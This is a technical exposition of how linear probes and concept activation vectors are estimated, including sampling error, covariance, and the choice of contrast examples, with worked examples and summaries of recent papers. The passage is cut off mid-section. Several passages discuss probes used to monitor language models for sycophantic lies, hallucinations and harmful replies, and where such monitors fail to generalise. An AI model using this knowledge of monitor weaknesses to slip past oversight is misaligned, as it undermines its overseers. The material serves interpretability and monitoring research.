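If two entries again have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, but the label is now "yes" whenever the first entry is positive, then u = (1, 0). For Gaussian activations, the class means differ by (1.60, 1.28), which has an alignment of 0.78 with u. The label does not depend on the second entry, which differs between the classes only because it is correlated with the first. A least-squares probe returns (1, 0). Unlike in the earlier example, the least-squares probe recovers u and the difference in class means does not. The worst-case alignment, here between Σu and u, is again 2√k/(1 + k), where k is now the condition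 number of Σ.

Labelled activations alone can't show whether the label causes a shift in the activations or depends on them. Two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance S and displacement v also fit the single-index model, with u = S⁻¹v, and they satisfy the linear-average condition even though the pooled data have two humps. Researchers therefore have to choose the estimator based on what the label means and what the vector is for. If a researcher prints a timestamp onto half the images, the label causes the shift and the difference of means estimates v. If the label records what the model then did with the activation h, the fitted probe estimates the direction on which that outcome depends, while the difference of means also includes whatever varies with that direction.

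### A perfect classifier with the wrong direction

Four examples are enough to show how the theorem fails. Let the activations be (1, 0), (4, 1), (−1, 0) and (−4, −1), and let the label be the sign of the first entry, so u = (1, 0). The examples vary in both directions. Least squares gives w = (1, −3), which scores the two positive examples 1 − 0 = 1 and 4 − 3 = 1 and the two negative ones −1. The fit has zero error and 100% accuracy, but its alignment with u is only 0.32, an angle of 72 degrees. It misclassifies the new activation (1, 1), with a score of −2.

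The second entry is 0 when the first is 1, and 1 when the first is 4, which is not a linear relation for data centred on zero. Thresholding removes the difference between 1 and 4 from the labels, so least squares uses the second entry to cancel that difference. If the labels were instead the values 1, 4, −1 and −4, least squares on the same four activations would return (1, 0).

The maximum-margin fit gives (1, 0), because only the examples nearest the boundary, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), constrain it. This result is partly luck, because if the examples were instead (1, 1), (4, 0) and their negatives, the maximum-margin fit would give (1, 1), which has an alignment of 0.71 with (1, 0). The difference of means gives (5, 1) for both sets of examples, an alignment of 0.98.

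More data of the same kind doesn't help least squares. We could add a million examples on the line segment between (1, 0) and (4, 1), along with their negatives, and (1, −3) would still give every one of them a score of exactly 1 or −1. Spread in the second entry does help. Replace each of the four examples with two copies, one with its second entry raised by t and one with it lowered by t. The least-squares weights become proportional to (1 + 10t², −3):

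| Shift t | Weights proportional to | Alignment with u | Accuracy on these examples | Accuracy on examples that vary equally in all directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −3) | 0.32 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.5 | (3.5, −3) | 0.76 | 100% | 77% |
| 1 | (11, −3) | 0.96 | 100% | 92% |
| 2 | (41, −3) | 1.00 | 100% | 98% |

The added variation is unrelated to the label, so a probe that leans on the second entry now pays for it with noisier scores.

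### Probes trained on a narrow range

In *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026) varied the range of the examples and compared the resulting directions. AlphaEarth is a Google model that condenses satellite data about a place into a vector of 64 numbers. Using 12.1 million vectors from the contiguous United States, they fitted ridge probes for six environmental properties at three scales: the whole country, each of five regions, and the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 500 locations, with each set of neighbours typically spanning 25 to 50 km.

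The probes predicted well. Nationally, they explained between 84% of the variance (for precipitation) and 98% (for elevation), and the median local probe for precipitation explained 93%. But the local directions had little in common with the national ones:

| Property | Cosine between local and national directions |
|---|---|
| Precipitation | 0.14 |
| Temperature | 0.21 |
| Vegetation index | 0.28 |
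| Elevation | 0.36 |
| Random directions | 0.10 |

If precipitation were exactly linear in the vector, unpenalised local and national probes would agree perfectly. Rahman and colleagues offer two explanations for why the probes disagree. The space may be curved, so that the direction of "wetter" differs from place to place, or the local probes may pick up local patterns of covariation that need not hold elsewhere. The fitting procedure probably contributes as well. Precipitation varies little within 50 km, so a local fit rests on small differences, and a probe with 64 weights and an offset, fitted to 100 examples of pure noise, would explain about 65% of their variance. The penalty also matters because standard ridge software adds it to the sum of the squared errors, not to their average, so a penalty of 1 counts about 120,000 times as heavily against 100 examples as against 12.1 million.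 The low cosines are good evidence that the probe direction depends on the range of examples, but weaker evidence about the shape of the space.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave the language model Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution. Across lists with means from 300 to 700, the activations lay along a smooth curve rather than a straight line. A classifier with one weight vector for each of nine means identified the mean with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. Neighbouring means had similar weight vectors, and the similarity decreased as the means grew further apart. The researchers could also construct the vector for one mean by interpolating between those for the means on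 either side.

They also trained a probe to tell a mean of 300 from one of 350 and found that it worked less and less well on pairs further up the range. Part of this drop could come from the probe's threshold, which presumably sits near 325, so the cosines are more direct evidence that the direction turns. On a curve like this, there is no single direction for "a higher mean", so a narrow range of examples yields the local slope and a wide range yields a compromise between slopes.

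Probes for the number of items in a list showed a similar limit. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) fitted ridge probes to activations from seven chat models that had read lists of 3 to 15 words. At the last layer, the probes recovered the right count for 92–98% of lists, while the models answered correctly for only 30–89%. The probes could interpolate between the lengths they were trained on but could not extrapolate beyond them. Ait Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that the models represent the count with limited resolution and not along an unbounded line. Another possible explanation is that short lists do not vary in some direction that matters for long ones.

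### Probes trained on one kind of example

Examples can cover a concept's full range and still be too uniform in other respects. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From the fourth layer on, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4–10 scored nearly every false statement above every true one. Affirmative training sentences alone cannot distinguish truth from a feature that tracks truth in affirmative sentences and falsehood in negated ones. At layer 7, this second feature accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and truth itself for about 10%, so the probe mostly learned the second feature. In the middle layers,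 truth accounted for more of the variance than the second feature did, and a probe trained on the same sentences also worked on negated statements.

They then put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple factual statements, the new probes were almost perpendicular to the old ones in early and middle layers. Rewording the instruction changed the direction much less, and probes trained on different wordings were closely aligned with one another. A shortage of data is therefore unlikely to explain the low cosines, because it affected all of these probes. With 1,116 training statements and 4,096 entries per probe, the data leave nearly 3,000 directions unconstrained, and the fitting rule determines the probe along them. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for vectors used to change a model's behaviour. Dropping some of the prompts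 used to build a vector barely moved it, while 42% of the variance in directions came from the concept taking different forms in different contexts.

Training a probe on more varied examples can recover a direction that narrower examples miss. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds, in Llama-3.3-70B. Each probe worked on the other four kinds but did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. So a shared direction existed, but the single-kind datasets were not enough to find it.

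Azizian and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion with seven question-answering datasets and Qwen 2.5 7B. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh lowered performance substantially, and no weighted sum of the six separate probes matched a probe trained on the seventh. But a probe trained on all seven was only slightly worse than the specialised probes. The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, since training on a mixture of tasks yields a direction that works for every task included in it. The direction may not work for an omitted task, because the variation in the other tasks may not include the variation that matters for that one.

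Both teams also compared weight vectors directly, and here plain cosines mislead. Most pairs in Azizian and colleagues' study had cosines below 0.5, which they read as evidence that each task has its own direction. Sampling error alone can produce lower values: ten toxicity probes trained on different 500-example subsets of one dataset had an average cosine of 0.25 in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025). Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore weight the cosine by the covariance Σ of the test data:

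wᵀΣw′ / √(wᵀΣw · w′ᵀΣw′)

The covariance-weighted cosine between two probes is the correlation between their scores on the test data, so it isn't affected by components along which those data don't vary. When one probe was trained on the test dataset and the other on a different dataset, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well the second probe transferred, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte extended the comparison to 24 datasets and three models. The weighted cosine accounted for at least 93% of the variation in every condition, and the plain cosine for as little as 6%.

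The weighted cosine measures whether two probes order a given set of examples alike, but it can't establish that they point the same way. In the four-point example, the scores of probes (1, −3) and (1, 0) have a correlation of 0.86, but the cosine between the probes is 0.32. On data that vary equally in all directions, the correlation would also be 0.32.

### Which combinations of concepts to include

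Researchers seldom have examples of every combination of the concepts in their data, and the combinations they do have can decide the direction. Take the texts about cats and happiness again, where the displacements are (1, 0) for cats and (1, 1) for happiness. Train a maximum-margin probe for cats on three of the four kinds of text:

- With "neither", "cats only" and "happy only", the probe points along (1, −1), the read-out direction, and also classifies the missing "both" texts correctly.
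- With "neither", "cats only" and "both", it points along (1, 0), and it mistakes the missing "happy only" texts for texts about cats.

Both probes classify all their own training texts correctly. If the displacement for happiness were (0, 1) instead, perpendicular to the one for cats, both training sets would give the direction (1, 0), and both probes would also classify the missing texts correctly.

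Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove a general converse for yes-or-no concepts. Their training sets contain one combination of k concepts and the k combinations that differ from it in a single concept. For two concepts, these are sets like those above. Suppose that probes trained by gradient descent on any such set classify all 2ᵏ combinations correctly and give the same probabilities whichever set they were trained on. Then the activations must be sums of one vector per concept, and the displacements of different concepts must be perpendicular. In the image model families CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, they found this structure only in part. Sums of concept vectors fitted the activations imperfectly, and the displacements were close to perpendicular. The models that came closer to this structure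 also classified unseen combinations more accurately.

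## How many examples a stable direction takes

Repeating a probing experiment with new examples of the same kind will give a somewhat different weight vector. The number of examples needed depends on the estimator and on whether the goal is a stable score or a stable direction.

### The error of a least-squares probe

Suppose the label is w·h + b plus noise that has variance σ² and is unrelated to the activation h. An unpenalised least-squares probe trained on n examples recovers w on average. Along an eigenvector of the covariance Σ with variance s, its error has a variance of roughly

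σ² / (n·s)

A direction along which the examples have a hundredth of the variance therefore needs a hundred times as many examples for the same precision. The approximation is accurate only when n is well above D, the number of entries in h. For Gaussian activations, the exact formula replaces n with n − D − 2, so with 5,000 examples and 4,096 entries the true error variance is 5.5 times the approximate one.

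Take activations with 100 entries, 1,000 examples and σ² = 1:

| Number of directions | Variance of the examples along each | Error variance of the probe along each | Share of the probe's total error | Share of the error of a difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.1% | 56% |
| 80 | 1 | 0.001 | 7% | 44% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 93% | 0.1% |

The ten directions in which the examples barely vary contribute almost all of the probe's total error of 1.08. If w has length 1, the probe's cosine with w is about 1/√(1 + 1.08), or 0.69. Two probes trained on separate samples have a cosine of about 1/(1 + 1.08), or 0.48, which is the square of 0.69. In practice w is unknown, but the square root of the cosine between two probes estimates each one's cosine with the average of many such probes. For the toxicity probes trained on 500 examples each, whose average cosine was 0.25,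 this estimate is about 0.5.

Estimation error affects the probe's scores much less than its direction. An error along a direction changes the scores in proportion to how much the activations vary along it, so s cancels and every direction adds the same σ²/n to the variance of the prediction error. In the example, the total variance rises from 1 to 1.1, even though the probe points 46 degrees away from w.

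A learning curve can therefore flatten long before the direction stabilizes. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes to monitor the language model Gemma-3-27B, using 10 to 590 conversations written by other models. He measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. With 80 conversations, probes for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies were within a few hundredths of their plateau, but probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction scored up to 0.21 lower than with 590. For all three concepts, about 7 to 11 examples of one kind of conversation gave half of the eventual gain on that kind. But examples of one way to disobey an instruction, such as refusing without reason, helped less with other ways, such as contradicting a supplied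 document. He did not compare the probes' directions, so these numbers apply only to detection.

A penalty makes the direction settle sooner. With ridge regression the error variance becomes σ²s / (n(s + λ)²), which never exceeds σ²/(4nλ) however small s is. In the example, λ = 0.1 cuts the total error from 1.08 to 0.075. The penalty also removes 91% of w's component along each of the ten low-variance directions, and no number of examples brings that back. If w has equal components along all 100 directions, the results are roughly:

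| Examples | Alignment with w, no penalty | Cosine between two probes, no penalty | Alignment with w, λ = 0.1 | Cosine between two probes, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 |

With 1,000 examples, the penalty clearly helps. With 100,000, the penalised probes all point in almost the same direction, but they are further from w than the unpenalised probes.

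### The error of a difference of means

The difference of means involves no inverse. Its total error is

tr(S₊)/n₊ + tr(S₋)/n₋

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of examples with and without the concept, and the trace, tr, adds up the variances of all the entries within a class. Most of this error lies in high-variance directions, as the last column of the first table shows. The number of entries matters only through the trace. If the trace is 10 times the squared length of d in both classes, about 185 examples per class give an alignment of 0.95, whether h has 100 entries or 10,000.

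Pairing the examples can reduce the error further. If a researcher runs the same prompt with and without the concept, whatever the two versions share cancels in the subtraction. The error is then the trace of the covariance of the paired differences, divided by the number of pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) used such pairs with Llama 2-7B-Chat, whose activations have 4,096 entries. Each pair repeated one multiple-choice question, once with the answer that shows a behaviour, such as preferring immediate rewards, and once with the answer that doesn't. The author averaged the differences over 250 pairs for each of 36 behaviours, a number of pairs chosen after testing how quickly the vectors converge.

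### Random contrast examples and the 1/N law

To build a CAV for stripes, an analyst may have only 50 striped photographs but can draw as many random ones as computing time allows. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, asked how much the vector depends on that draw. They held the concept examples fixed, let the number N of random contrast examples grow, and proved for penalised logistic regression that

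√N (w_N − w_∞) → Normal(0, V)

When the number of contrast examples N is large, the fitted vector w_N scatters around its limit w_∞ with a covariance of about V/N, where V is a fixed covariance matrix. Ten times as many contrast examples therefore cut the variance to about a tenth. The proof requires the contrast examples to surround the mean of the concept examples and to have light tails. It also assumes that w_N converges to some limit, so the theorem establishes only the rate of convergence.

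An identity in their proof shows what the limit is. For Gaussian contrast examples with mean μ₋ and covariance S₋, it reduces to

w_∞ = (S₋ + (λ/n₊)I)⁻¹(m₊ − μ₋)

where m₊ is the mean of the n₊ concept examples. This is the ridge direction again, with the covariance of the contrast examples alone. Unlimited contrast examples therefore leave the tilt caused by covariance in place, along with any sampling error in m₊. For the difference of means, 50 concept examples and 50 contrast examples give an error of 0.04 times the trace, if both groups have the same trace. Raising N to 300 lowers this to 0.023, and no N brings it below 0.02. Wenkmann and Garreau's own formula for this estimator, tr(S₋)/N, leaves out the first group because they treat it as fixed. When they varied the number of concept examples instead, larger sets also gave more stable vectors.

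Their experiments covered image classifiers, an income predictor for census records, text models and models that combine images with text. For each N from 10 to 300 they computed 50 vectors, each from a new random sample, and added up the variances of the entries across the 50. They repeated this ten times and fitted the curve a/N + b to the results. For an early layer of ResNet-50 and the concepts striped, zigzagged and dotted, the fits were:

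| Estimator | a | b | Variance at N = 300 as a share of that at N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.71 | 0.10 | 14% |
| Support vector machine (hinge loss) | 3.01 | 0.49 | 63% |
| Difference of means | 7.24 | 0.01 | 5% |
| Exact 1/N decay | – | 0 | 3% |

Wenkmann and Garreau describe the variance as falling approximately as 1/N for every estimator and data type. That fits the difference of means well, but it overstates the decay for the support vector machine, the default in the original CAV software, whose variance hardly falls in this range. Randomness in training is one possible reason. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that all 148 of its concepts were perfectly separable, because the activations had far more entries than there were examples, and that two common training algorithms then gave clearly different vectors. But changing the random starting point made almost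 no difference in Wenkmann and Garreau's census experiment.

For applications that need a stable vector, they recommend the difference of means with as many contrast examples as the budget allows. It was the most stable estimator for a given computing time, although TCAV scores can be unstable even when the vector is stable. They also found that the different estimators gave very similar vectors. The weights of the 150 reasoning probes, however, pointed far from the difference of means, so switching to the more stable estimator there would also mean estimating a different direction.

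### Estimating the covariance

A classifier's weights approximate S⁻¹d, so errors in either S or d affect them. For activations with D entries, the covariance matrix S has D(D + 1)/2 free parameters. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) report 2.4 to 4.7 million covariance parameters for the three small language models they probed, but the formula gives 2.1 million for their smallest activations, which have 2,048 entries.

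Suppose the true S is the identity matrix, so all its eigenvalues are 1. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix estimated from n examples spread from (1 − √(D/n))² to (1 + √(D/n))². Inverting the estimate gives too much weight to the directions whose variance it understates. Even if we know d exactly, the alignment of the resulting weights with the ideal ones is only √(1 − D/n):

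| Examples per entry | Range of estimated eigenvalues | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.002–3.8 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.09–2.9 | 0.71 |
| 6.5 | 0.37–1.9 | 0.92 |
| 400 | 0.90–1.1 | 1.00 |

For any other S, √(1 − D/n) is the within-class correlation between the scores of the estimated and ideal probes, and the alignment between their directions can be much lower. With fewer examples than entries (n < D), the estimate of S has no inverse.

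Shrinkage is the usual remedy. It replaces the estimate Ŝ with

(1 − α)Ŝ + αmI

where m is the average variance per entry and α lies between 0 and 1. This raises the smallest eigenvalues and lowers the largest. Apart from its length, the resulting weight vector is the ridge direction with λ = αm/(1 − α), so shrinkage also pulls the probe towards the difference of means. The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates α from the data, and chooses a large value only when the sampling noise in Ŝ is large compared with the structure that shrinkage would remove.

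Bhandari and colleagues tested both remedies, more data and shrinkage. They had models answer trivia questions, appended "True" or "False" to each answer, and trained probes to detect whether that verdict was right. For Llama-3.2-3B, increasing the training set from 20,000 examples (6.5 per entry of the activation vector) to 1.22 million (400 per entry) raised the linear discriminant's AUROC from 0.557 to 0.610. For Qwen2.5-3B, it rose from 0.599 to 0.632. The researchers chose the best layer for each probe, and the two Llama figures come from different layers, so the extra data may not account for all of Llama's gain.

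With the full data, shrinkage barely changed the results. The Ledoit–Wolf method set α below 0.0001 everywhere, and tuning α on validation data changed the AUROC by at most 0.01. Setting α to 1, which discards all correlations between entries, lowered the validation AUROC from 0.61–0.77 to 0.52–0.65. The probes evidently needed the correlations, and 400 examples per entry were enough to estimate them.

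Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, used far fewer examples per activation entry. They trained probes to tell factual from hallucinated answers in three models with about 4,000 entries per activation, on datasets of 4,135 to 20,000 examples. The average AUROC was 0.834 for the difference of means, 0.920 for a linear discriminant with shrinkage, and 0.952 for logistic regression with a strong penalty. Whitening the activations before fitting the same logistic regression lowered its AUROC to 0.790, which they attribute to amplified noise in low-variance directions. Adjusting for covariance helped here too, but only with a safeguard against sampling error in the covariance estimate.

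### A distribution of vectors in place of one

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, address unstable vectors with Gaussian Concept Subspace. For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "town", they had GPT-4o write 5,000 descriptions that fit the concept and 5,000 that don't. They drew 1,000 of each at random, trained a logistic-regression probe, and repeated this 1,000 times. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the 1,000 weight vectors, treating the entries as independent, and sampled new vectors from within one standard deviation of the mean.

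In three language models, the trained vectors had cosines of about 0.8–0.9 with one another, and the sampled vectors had cosines above 0.93. The sampling rule explains the higher cosines, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as a sign of a more robust representation. The rule keeps every entry within one standard deviation of its mean. This reduces the variance to 29% of its original value, which raises a cosine of 0.80 to 0.93 without adding any information about the concept. The spread of the trained vectors also isn't evidence that "bird" has several directions, because repeated sampling would produce such a spread around a single direction.

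Averaging many probes reduces sampling error, but so does training one probe on all the data. In a test where the vectors were used to turn angry film reviews into joyful ones, the average of the sampled vectors reached a best joyfulness score of 2.98, a single probe trained on all the examples reached 3.02, and the difference of means reached 1.80. The text was somewhat more fluent at the averaged vector's best setting than at the single probe's.

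### Stable estimates of the wrong direction

More examples from a dataset bring the estimated direction closer to the one that unlimited data of the same kind would give, but that direction may still differ from the general direction for the concept. Lee and colleagues show that this difference can be large. They split the questions in the TruthfulQA dataset into two groups by topic and computed the difference of means for each. The two vectors had an average cosine of 0.85, so the estimate was fairly stable. Between TruthfulQA and two other hallucination datasets, the average cosine was about 0.12. Sampling error can't explain a drop that large, and at most one of these vectors can be close to a general direction for hallucination.

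The same paper also reports a small test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A probe trained on ready-made true and false answers from TruthfulQA reached an AUROC of 0.943 on answers of the same kind. But the difference of means from those answers had an AUROC of 0.477, no better than guessing, on answers the model had written itself. Its cosine with the difference of means for the model's own answers was −0.095. The second vector came from only 817 examples, so sampling error may have lowered the cosine, but the AUROC does not depend on that vector. More ready-made answers would have made the first vector more repeatable but no better at detecting the model's own errors.

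## How the choice of examples without the concept changes the direction

A probe for stripes learns whatever separates the activations of the striped photographs from those of the contrast examples. Replacing random contrast photographs with photographs of dots, plain cloth or television static changes the weight vector, even though the striped photographs and the network stay the same. The difference of means, d, and the ideal classifier, S⁻¹d, both depend on the mean of the contrast examples, so neither gives a direction for stripes alone.

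### The limit with unlimited contrast examples

Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, worked out what logistic regression without a penalty converges to when one class stays fixed and the other grows without bound. He had fraud detection and drug discovery in mind, but a small concept set with many random contrast examples fits the same case. As before, m₊ is the mean activation of the n₊ concept examples and N is the number of contrast examples. As N grows, the offset b falls roughly as −log N, because the concept becomes ever rarer in the data. The weights approach the vector w that satisfies

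m₊ = E₋[exp(w·h) h] / E₋[exp(w·h)]

where E₋ is the average over the distribution of contrast activations. The right-hand side is a weighted mean in which each contrast activation h has the weight exp(w·h). Logistic regression therefore finds the w whose exponential weights move the mean of the contrast examples onto the mean of the concept examples. For instance, suppose activations have a single entry, which is 0 in half of the contrast examples and 1 in the other half, and the concept mean is 0.8. The ones then need four times the weight of the zeros, so exp(w) = 4 and w = 1.39.

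The equation follows from two properties of the best fit. The predicted probabilities of all the examples add up to n₊, and the sum of all the activations, each multiplied by its predicted probability, equals n₊m₊. When contrast examples vastly outnumber concept examples, every predicted probability is tiny and close to exp(w·h + b), and the few concept examples contribute almost nothing to either sum. This leaves

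N exp(b) E₋[exp(w·h)] = n₊

N exp(b) E₋[exp(w·h) h] = n₊m₊

Dividing the second equation by the first gives Owen's limit.

The concept examples affect the limit only through their mean. Owen checked this on 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active against a target. When he replaced all 608 with a single example at their mean, the new fit's scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with the original ones. A concept set of half zebras and half striped shirts would therefore give the same limit as a single point midway between the two groups' means, even if no striped photograph has an activation near that point. When the rare class has separate clusters, Owen suggests fitting one regression per cluster.

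The whole distribution of the contrast examples matters, because each example's weight, exp(w·h), depends on where it lies. *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (Glasserman and Li, 2021) proved that a broad family of loss functions shares Owen's limit. It also showed that the limiting w is the best classifier for separating the contrast examples from a hypothetical concept class, namely the distribution with mean m₊ that is hardest to tell apart from them. In effect, logistic regression takes the concept's location from the concept examples and its shape from the contrast examples. If the analyst gives both classes the same total weight, a common option in software, the predicted probabilities no longer shrink to zero, and the arrangement of the concept examples matters again.

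### Gaussian contrast examples

If the contrast activations are Gaussian with mean μ₋ and covariance S₋, we can solve for w. Multiplying their density by exp(w·h) and completing the square gives another Gaussian, with the same covariance and the mean μ₋ + S₋w. Setting this mean equal to m₊ gives

w = S₋⁻¹(m₊ − μ₋)

This is Wenkmann and Garreau's limit for Gaussian contrast examples without the penalty, and it holds however the concept examples are distributed. Take a concept mean of (2, 1) and three different contrast sets:

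| Contrast mean | Contrast covariance | Limiting w | Cosine with the first w | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | I | (2, 1) | 1 | (2, 1) |
| (0, 0) | diag(4, 1) | (0.5, 1) | 0.80 | (2, 1) |
| (0, 1) | I | (2, 0) | 0.89 | (2, 0) |

In the second set, the first entry has a standard deviation of 2, so a value of 2 is one standard deviation above average and is weaker evidence of the concept. The entry's weight falls from 2 to 0.5. In the third set, the contrast examples average 1 in the second entry, so that entry no longer separates the classes. The vectors from the second and third sets are 63 degrees apart, although they come from the same concept examples.

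Random photographs are more likely to form clusters than a single Gaussian cloud. Owen also covers mixtures of Gaussians, for which the exponential weights change each cluster's share of the total as well as its position. Suppose the first entry of h measures how much a photograph looks like an animal and the second how striped it looks. The concept examples are zebras, with mean (3, 3). The contrast set mixes photographs with neither property, centred on (0, 0), and unstriped animals, centred on (3, 0), and both clusters have covariance I. Solving Owen's equation gives:

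| Unstriped animals in the contrast set | Their share after reweighting | Limiting w | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| 1% | 49% | (1.52, 3) | (2.97, 3) |
| 50% | 83% | (0.52, 3) | (1.5, 3) |
| 100% | 100% | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |

When unstriped animals make up 1% of the examples without the concept, the difference of means barely changes, but logistic regression's weight on the first entry falls by half. A few such near misses among thousands of random photographs can therefore greatly change the direction that logistic regression finds.

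Such dependence on rare examples makes the limit slow to reach. The variance of w around its limit falls as 1/N, but Goldman and Zhang (2022), in *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, found that the constant can be enormous. For one Gaussian entry with variance 1, the variance of w is approximately

exp(z²)(1 + z²) / N

where z is the distance between the concept mean and the contrast mean in standard deviations. A standard error of 0.1 takes about 540 contrast examples when z is 1, 27,000 when z is 2 and 8 million when z is 3. (Goldman and Zhang give a rougher figure of 100 million for the last case.) At z = 3, only about one contrast example in 740 lies beyond the concept mean, and the reweighting depends heavily on those few.

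A gap of 3 is not unusual for a concept that a network represents clearly. If both classes are Gaussian with the same variance, a threshold halfway between their means classifies 93% of examples correctly at this gap. For concepts this easy to detect, a probe trained on a few hundred contrast examples is far from Owen's limit unless a penalty stabilizes it.

### Contrast examples must surround the concept mean

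No reweighting can move a mean outside the range of the data. If contrast values are always 0 or 1, no set of positive weights gives them a mean of 1.5, and a mean of exactly 1 would need an infinite w. Owen's theorem therefore requires the contrast distribution to surround the concept mean: there must be some ε > 0 and δ > 0 such that, for every vector r of length 1,

P₋[(h − m₊)·r > ε] > δ

where P₋ is the probability under the contrast distribution. In whichever direction we leave the concept mean, more than a share δ of the contrast examples must lie more than ε further out. This includes the direction of the concept itself, so some photographs without stripes must look more striped to the network than the average striped one.

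Wenkmann and Garreau call this a weak condition that generally holds in practice. They illustrate it with activations from their census model, projected onto two dimensions, where the points lie on all sides of the mean. But the condition concerns every direction, and there are several ways for it to fail:

- If a probe separates the training examples perfectly, as in *Probing the Probes*, all the contrast examples lie on one side of the concept mean.
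- If there are no more contrast examples than entries in h, the examples lie in a flat subset of the space and cannot surround any point.
- Many networks replace negative activations with zero. If some entry is zero in every concept example, no contrast example can lie below the concept mean in that entry.

The first two failures concern the sample and may disappear with more contrast examples. The third can persist however many the analyst draws.

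Owen gives an example of failure in which the contrast values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two concept examples, at 0.5 and 2, have a mean of 1.25, outside that range. The fitted weight grew from 2.85 with 10 contrast examples to 9.54 with 100,000 and showed no sign of levelling off. When he drew the contrast values from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are too heavy for the theorem, the weight shrank towards zero instead.

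A penalty keeps w finite when the contrast examples fail to surround the concept mean. If the fit minimises the summed logistic loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², Wenkmann and Garreau's proof gives the limit

m₊ − (λ/n₊)w = E₋[exp(w·h) h] / E₋[exp(w·h)]

The reweighted mean now has to go only part of the way to m₊, but how far it goes depends on λ, and so does the direction of w. For example, let the first entry of the contrast activations be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the second be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the first. If the concept mean is (1, 1.5), it lies outside the range of the second entry. The difference of means is (1, 1), and the penalised limits are:

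| λ/n₊ | Limiting w | Alignment with the difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.09, 0.10) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.81) | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | (0.91, 5.06) | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | (0.99, 50) | 0.72 |

As the penalty weakens, the second weight grows without bound and w turns towards (0, 1), which leaves out the first entry even though the concept shifts it by one standard deviation. Adding concept examples while keeping λ fixed has the same effect, because only the ratio λ/n₊ matters.

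The result also depends on whether the software sums or averages the loss. Glasserman and Li cite *Issues Using Logistic Regression with Class Imbalance*, by Li, Bellotti and Adams, for the result that penalised weights shrink to zero as the imbalance grows. This happens when the software averages the loss over all the examples, because the concept examples' share of the loss vanishes while the penalty stays the same. The weights still keep a definite direction as they shrink, because a strong penalty turns them towards the difference of means, as in ridge regression.

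A support vector machine can also fail to find the direction. In Wenkmann and Garreau's limit for it, the concept examples drop out of the objective, and w = 0 is a solution. With a finite contrast set, w is exactly zero if m₊ is a weighted average of contrast activations in which no weight exceeds 1/n₊. The machine then minimizes its objective by labelling everything "no concept". Giving the two classes equal total weight prevents this, unless their means coincide.

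### One concept in two image collections

*Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) calls the distribution of examples without the concept "rather arbitrary" and says its influence is largely overlooked. Some of the paper's experiments used random noise for these examples. A probe that separates blue images from noise can succeed by detecting anything that images have and noise lacks, such as smooth regions of any colour.

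FastCAV subtracts the mean of all the examples from the concept mean. The direction still depends on the choice of contrast examples, because the overall mean lies on the line between the concept mean and the contrast mean. FastCAV's vector is therefore the difference between those two means, multiplied by the contrast examples' share of the data.

Schnoor and colleagues consider a worst case in which an attacker manipulates the concept vector. The TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs for which moving along the vector raises the class output, and the attacker can push this score towards 0 or 1 for chosen classes. This is good evidence that the scores depend on the vector, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary change of contrast set would move them.

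For ordinary changes of dataset, the best evidence comes from Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They studied a network, ResNet-18, that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and used two public collections with labelled objects as sources of probing examples: ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. For each of 32 concepts they trained one penalised logistic-regression probe per collection on the network's second-to-last layer, with the images that lacked the concept as contrast examples. They report five concepts, picked at random, and the mean over all 32:

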